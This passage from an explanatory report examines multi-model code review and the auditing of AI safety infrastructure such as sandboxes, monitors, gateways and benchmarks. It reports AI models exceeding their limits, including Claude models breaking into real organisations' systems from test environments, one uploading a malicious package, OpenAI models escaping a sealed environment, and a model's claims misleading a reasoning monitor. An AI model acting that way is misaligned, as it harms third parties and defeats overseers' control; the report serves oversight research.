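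Only ten of the experiment's 30 texts are code, and few of the errors are security flaws. On code, Claude's fresh-session review had the highest F1 (40.7%), ahead of GPT-5.4 with the request (37.2%) and without it (29.8%). On the tutorials, every cross-model reviewer beat every same-model one. The 56.7% covers all three kinds of text, so the benefit of mixing models could come largely from the tutorials and be smaller for code.

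When it had the request, GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors in code than Claude (40.0% against 36.7%). It scored lower because it also reported more findings that matched no planted error. Some of these may be real errors, since Song counted any finding outside the list of 150 planted errors as a false positive.

A more basic problem is that the experiment may not test for shared blind spots. Claude planted the errors on purpose, in separate sessions, rather than making them while trying to write correct code. A model could be good at finding planted errors but still miss the mistakes it tends to make itself.

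A program decided whether a finding matched a planted error, mainly by comparing line numbers and keywords. A finding on the exact line of a planted error could get credit even if it described a different problem. The keywords were mostly Korean, but Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-session reviews in English in the run behind the headline figures. The program may therefore have given Claude too little credit, which would exaggerate the mixed pair's lead over two Claude reviews.

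The records for Claude's reviews are also incomplete. Song excluded one run of 30 sessions because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so they may not be unedited model output. Another 14 cross-model sessions failed, which left 856 of the 900. Song also reports that the remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check against.

**False alarms from a different model.** Mixing models also introduces a new kind of mistake, false alarms caused by gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. A keyword search attributed 187 of the 1,995 false positives from outside models (9%) to such gaps. In 136 of them, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature used in the text didn't exist. An auditor could expect the same when an older model reviews code that uses a library released after the model was trained.

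Song's only security test was a small audit of two C libraries by three models, each in the roles of attacker, defender and software architect. The findings of two models in the same role had a Jaccard overlap of 0.15 on average, compared with 0.23 for one model in two different roles. Changing the model therefore varied the findings more than changing the role did, but nobody checked whether the findings were real.

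### One company's models

Anthropic's process for its Claude Code tool is a prominent case of same-model review. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code. Several Claude agents then look for bugs in parallel, other Claude agents vote on each finding, and a separate security review, also done by Claude, can block the change. Between June and September, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, and the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%.

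paddo, a software blogger, thinks the process is good but wants a second company's model in it. In paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. That sounds damning, but another Claude review would also have found something. On Conduit, a second run of the same model added about a third more flaws on average. AI reviewers also tend to overrate severity, so "serious" may not mean much unless a person checked the bugs.

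The fall in reverted changes is decent evidence for Anthropic's process, but it doesn't settle the question either. Teams revert a change when somebody notices a problem, so a vulnerability that Claude writes and every Claude reviewer overlooks wouldn't show up in that figure until somebody else found it.

*AI monocultures* (Friedman, 2026) calls reliance on one company's models the code review problem that nobody is talking about. It compares this to planting a field with a single crop, which one disease can destroy, because one weakness in those models could get past every check a team runs. Friedman runs Qodo, which sells AI code review and would profit if companies bought independent review tools. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but Song's results suggest that a weak model from another company adds less than the farming comparison implies. A strong one may be worth adding for its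 ability alone.

Buying the review tool from another company doesn't guarantee a different model. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), a large study of AI reviews on AI-written changes, could identify only the products involved, because public records rarely show which model a product uses. Two products may run the same model, and one product may run several, as Copilot does. The study proposes an experiment that the field lacks, which would plant known vulnerabilities in realistic pull requests and compare reviewers whose model is the same as the one that wrote the code, related to it, or unrelated. Flaws that the authoring model introduced by accident would be an even better test than planted ones.

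### Whether agents can replace human reviewers

This would matter less if a person read every change carefully, but many teams can no longer do that. In the survey that Kerner reports, half the respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% called review capacity their biggest bottleneck. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones.

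Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that teams should stop requiring human review of routine changes. According to Monperrus, human reviewers were never very good at finding deep bugs, and one well-known paper about Microsoft found that reviews mostly improve maintainability and spread knowledge. Monperrus also argues that when an AI writes hundreds of plausible lines, a person can't check them properly and ends up approving whatever looks right and passes the tests, which gives a false sense of security and delays delivery. Monperrus therefore proposes that independent agents review the code and that people step in only when the agents are unsure or the change is risky.

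The paper offers no new data and doesn't compare human and agent reviews of the same changes. Its case against human review is fairly convincing, but it doesn't show that agents catch what people miss. The paper also describes agent reviews as deterministic, but in the Conduit scans, two runs of the same model often produced quite different lists.

The first objection Monperrus answers is that a model may silently approve a flaw it doesn't recognize. Monperrus proposes consensus review, in which several agents, possibly based on different models, must all approve a change. Agents should also be able to say that they don't know.

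Requiring every agent to approve a change means that a single objection blocks it, which is the same as pooling their objections. Flaws that are hard for all the agents to detect still get through, and each added agent blocks some more good changes. If a person has to deal with those blocked changes, part of the human review bottleneck returns.

The second objection is that models may share blind spots. Monperrus accepts that a model may miss the kinds of vulnerabilities it tends to write, and recommends using top models specialized in security for the final approval. Song's results suggest that a stronger reviewer would help, but that wouldn't remove the correlation between the models' errors. In the N-version experiment described earlier, which Monperrus co-authored, coding agents from different companies made the same geometry mistake. A consensus rule would let such a mistake through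 if every reviewing agent missed it.

Text inside the code can also mislead a reviewing model into approving a change, and Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this.

Other objections are that human reviewers sometimes notice when a change doesn't fit the design of the whole system or harms users' privacy, and that the law expects a named person to be responsible for a decision. Monperrus replies that design documents and separate architecture reviews are better places to address system design, and that ethical questions belong in planning and in monitoring after release.

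Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, also observes that agents write code much faster than people can read it, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that skill at reviewing is more valuable because deciding whether to trust code is now the hard part. Osmani uses Claude Code and Codex to sort incoming pull requests. The two works differ less in practice than their titles suggest, since both let agents do the first pass.

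They differ over who makes the final decision on an ordinary change. Monperrus would still keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. Much of the security-critical software that teams audit with several models would therefore still need human approval.

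## Auditing the software that AI safety depends on

Some security-critical software exists to keep AI systems themselves in check. This safety infrastructure includes:

- sandboxes, which are isolated environments where an AI agent can run commands without reaching other systems
- monitors, which track what an agent does and raise an alarm or stop it
- filters, which block prohibited requests and answers
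- access gateways, which pass requests from applications to AI models and enforce rules about them
- evaluation code, which gives a model tasks and scores the results

If attackers exploit a flaw in an online shop, the shop or its customers will probably notice eventually. A missed flaw in a safeguard can stay hidden much longer. A broken monitor raises no alarms, so it looks the same as a working monitor watching a well-behaved agent. Evaluation code with a bug still produces a score, and a developer may use that score to decide whether a model is safe to release.

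Anthropic tries not to train its models on their own written reasoning, because this could teach them to hide that reasoning. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a fraction of the company's training runs had done so by accident. Anthropic traced the problem to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the training tasks.

Some flaws may also be deliberate. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that auditors often missed sabotage in AI safety research (*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*).

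There is little direct evidence on how well a group of models audits safety infrastructure. The closest studies cover two benchmarks and one gateway, and they don't show how many flaws models would miss in a sandbox, monitor or filter.

### Five models check two benchmarks

A benchmark task for AI agents consists of a written instruction, a reference solution, a scoring script and environment settings. Each part can look fine by itself and still contradict another. In one task, the instruction specified molecules in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the scoring script checked for drug names.

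In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that gives a model all four parts of a task in a single request and asks it to find defects. They ran the tool separately with five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the audit found 12 defects, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. Nine subject-matter experts had helped check the tasks before publication. Claude Opus 4.6 pinpointed 10 of the 12 defects, each of the other four models pinpointed 7, and all five together pinpointed 11. But the 12 came from the audit, so these figures don't show how many other defects the models missed.

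The test on BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, is more informative because its answer key came from human experts, who had revised 17 of 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 issues. A finding counts as an exact match if it identifies the same cause as the experts did, and as a partial match if it only flags the right area.

| Reviewers | Exact matches (of 24) | Exact or partial | Findings | Cost |
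|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 19 | 66 | $5.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 21 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 23 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 14 | 43 | $2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 14 | 58 | $3.64 |
| Any of the five (pooling) | 20 | 23 | 383 | $14.38 |
| At least two | 15 | 23 | – | $14.38 |
| At least three (majority) | 11 | 21 | – | $14.38 |

Pooling the models' findings gave 20 exact matches, compared with 13 for the best single model and 11 for a majority vote. The average model found 44% of the issues exactly, so voting was likely to reduce recall. The models also tended to miss the same issues. If their misses had been independent, about one issue would have been missed by all five models, but four were.

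The case for pooling is weaker if partial matches are good enough. Gemini 3.0 Flash alone flagged 23 of the 24 issues at least partially, as many as the whole pool, and cost 53 cents. A person who has to check every finding may only need to know where to look. The comparison also doesn't include running one model five times, so some of the pool's gain in exact matches could come from the extra runs.

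The number of exact matches also depends on which model decides whether a finding describes the same problem as an expert's revision. The pool had 20 matches when Gemini 3.0 Flash decided, 19 with GPT-5.4 and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tu and colleagues checked the matches behind the headline figure by hand and found no mistakes. Some of the paper's authors work for Phylo, the company that published the expert revisions, although they report that the experts worked independently of the tool.

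Only 111 of the 383 pooled findings matched an expert issue even partially. Another 24 described five distinct problems that the experts hadn't listed, all strong possible contradictions. All five models flagged one of these, in which the reference solution dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. The remaining 248 findings (65%) were general complaints about scoring, disputes over defensible scientific choices, requests for information that the agent already had, and unimportant clarifications.

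Sorting the 272 unmatched findings took less than an hour, or about 13 seconds each, compared with about 15 minutes per candidate in the Forescout study of networking software. The sorting was probably faster because most of these findings were easy to dismiss. Tu and colleagues still consider expert review necessary. They recommend that a person approve each fix because the models' confidence scores are not calibrated and fixing a task changes what the benchmark measures.

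The defects had distorted scores in both directions. When the ScienceAgentBench team later released a corrected version, four of the five reported scores rose by 0.3 to 2.0 points and one fell by 1.9. These changes are small, and the benchmark tests scientific work. A defect that lowers scores would be more worrying in a test for dangerous abilities, because it could make a model look safer than it is.

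The audit is decent evidence that several models can help check evaluation code. It is much weaker evidence that they can help check sandboxes and monitors, because each model received a small task with all the relevant parts and didn't have to find the faulty file in a large codebase.

### Gaps in a gateway's own rules

Conduit, the gateway that 24 models scanned in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, is closer to real safety infrastructure. Of the 265 confirmed security flaws, 68 (26%) were ways around the gateway's guardrails and policies, which made this the largest class.

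One published example involves a rule about where the gateway may send requests. The code had several checks in different places, but an outdated route skipped them, and nothing checked the final destination just before the request went out. To find a flaw like this, a reviewer has to look for a path that no check covers, because reading each check separately won't reveal the flaw.

The category with 68 flaws covers policies as well as guardrails, so it's unclear how many of these flaws would let harmful requests or answers through. The figure also doesn't show that programmers write guardrails worse than other code, because a gateway consists largely of rules about requests.

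It is also unclear how serious the flaws are. The models rated 91 of the 265 flaws high or critical, but feedback from maintainers suggests that such ratings are usually too high.

The instructions for the models' self-check are also a poor fit for safety infrastructure. Under them, the failure of a backup protection is not a vulnerability if a primary control still blocks the attack. This rule is a sensible way to keep a bug list short, but developers of AI systems rely on several imperfect layers of protection, and a reviewer following it would discard evidence that a backup layer had failed.

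### Test environments with an open internet connection

In July 2026, Anthropic found that some of its test environments had relied largely on one layer. Anthropic tests each model's hacking skills before release with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. An outside partner, Irregular, built the environments for some of these exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the connection was open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither company knew this.

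In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models used this connection to gain unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic also blames the models, which it found reckless and too ready to explain away evidence that their targets were real. But it believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

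A review of the source code might not have caught the mistake, because the prompt, the task and the scoring script could all have been correct. Whether a machine can reach the internet depends on network settings, which may not be in the code under review and can change afterwards. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner, so a reviewer who saw only one company's part might have found nothing wrong. If the setting was in a file that a model could read, comparing it with the prompt could have exposed the contradiction. Tu and colleagues' tool makes a similar comparison between an instruction and a scoring script.

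A simpler way to find out is to try to connect from inside the environment. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation of its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The evaluators should also have the model examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This resembles the proof stage of a code audit.

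A code audit might have helped more in another incident that month, when OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software vulnerability to leave a sealed test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Code reviewers look for such vulnerabilities, though nobody has shown that a panel of models would have found this one.

Evaluators can misconfigure their own systems too. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported that attackers tried and failed in May to reach its internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally left exposed.

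The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

Anthropic searched all the transcripts it thought relevant but missed the fourth incident, because it had left out a set that also involved internet access. It found the incident, which dated from January, in August while assembling transcripts for METR's planned investigation. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious.

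Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. The monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behavior. Other monitors, which check a model's written reasoning afterward, would have caught two of the incidents but not the one with Mythos 5, because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation misled the monitor. Adding more monitors of the same type might not help if the same claims mislead them all.

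### What independent verification adds

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts with deep access to non-public information verify the safety and security claims of leading AI companies. They argue that the public is right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the results in other industries. Some coauthors work for organizations, such as METR, that assess AI companies, and would probably benefit from more demand for audits.

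The proposal has four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on information from the company at the lower levels, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by it. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for the whole field, and the second level for the most advanced companies.

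Brundage and colleagues propose that audit results expire when the system changes, and that automated monitoring cover whatever changes quickly. Reviewing code with several models suits this part of their proposal because a team could repeat a $14 audit after every change, which would be impractical with human experts.

But running more models doesn't widen the scope of an audit. The proposal covers a company's practices as a whole, including hardware, information security and safety decisions, because checking only one component can give the wrong idea of the overall risk. Five models could have correctly agreed that the evaluation code was fine while the test environment was still unsafe because of its open internet connection.

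Reviews can also be more or less independent. METR has published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on different terms, though neither was a code audit.

- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions.
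- In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive other non-public data as well. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended on it.

In the November review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A company could come to the same doubt by using its own panel of models, but it would decide whether to tell anyone else.

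Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators cover isolation, clear limits on what the model may attack, and live monitoring, and Anthropic says it follows them internally too. The rules help evaluators run tests safely, but they don't put an outsider in charge of checking Anthropic. The company's agreement with METR on the four incidents comes closer to outside oversight. It gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks.

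### Who chooses and runs the reviewers

A developer that audits its own safeguards picks the models, writes the prompts, selects the code, and decides which findings to reject and what to publish. These choices can change the result a lot, as different prompts did in the SRLabs tests.

Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favorable auditor. Shopping around is much easier with models, because a company could change the prompt, run the review again and publish the list with the fewest problems. None of the evidence here suggests that a company has done this, but an outsider who sees only the final report can't tell how many runs came before it.

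Developers also have practical reasons to use their own models. Those models may be among the best available, and a company may not want to send its safeguard code to a competitor. Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts of Claude's own behavior, and uses its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. A model from another company might catch something Claude misses, although models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

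An audit also depends on the people who review its findings. In spring 2026, Anthropic stopped changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and ways to cheat. It later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from its automated monitors as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for too long. Another model wouldn't have helped in those cases, because the monitors had already found the problem, and it could have made things worse by adding more false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

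Outside auditors could run several models themselves. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria instead of only confirming the company's chosen approach. For a code review, that would presumably include choosing the models and seeing the rejected findings. The auditors would need the code, which is sensitive because a flaw in a safeguard could help someone get around it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting some auditors view such material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or using AI to summarize what a company can't share directly. Auditors who relied on a summary would also have to trust the model that wrote it and whoever chose that model.
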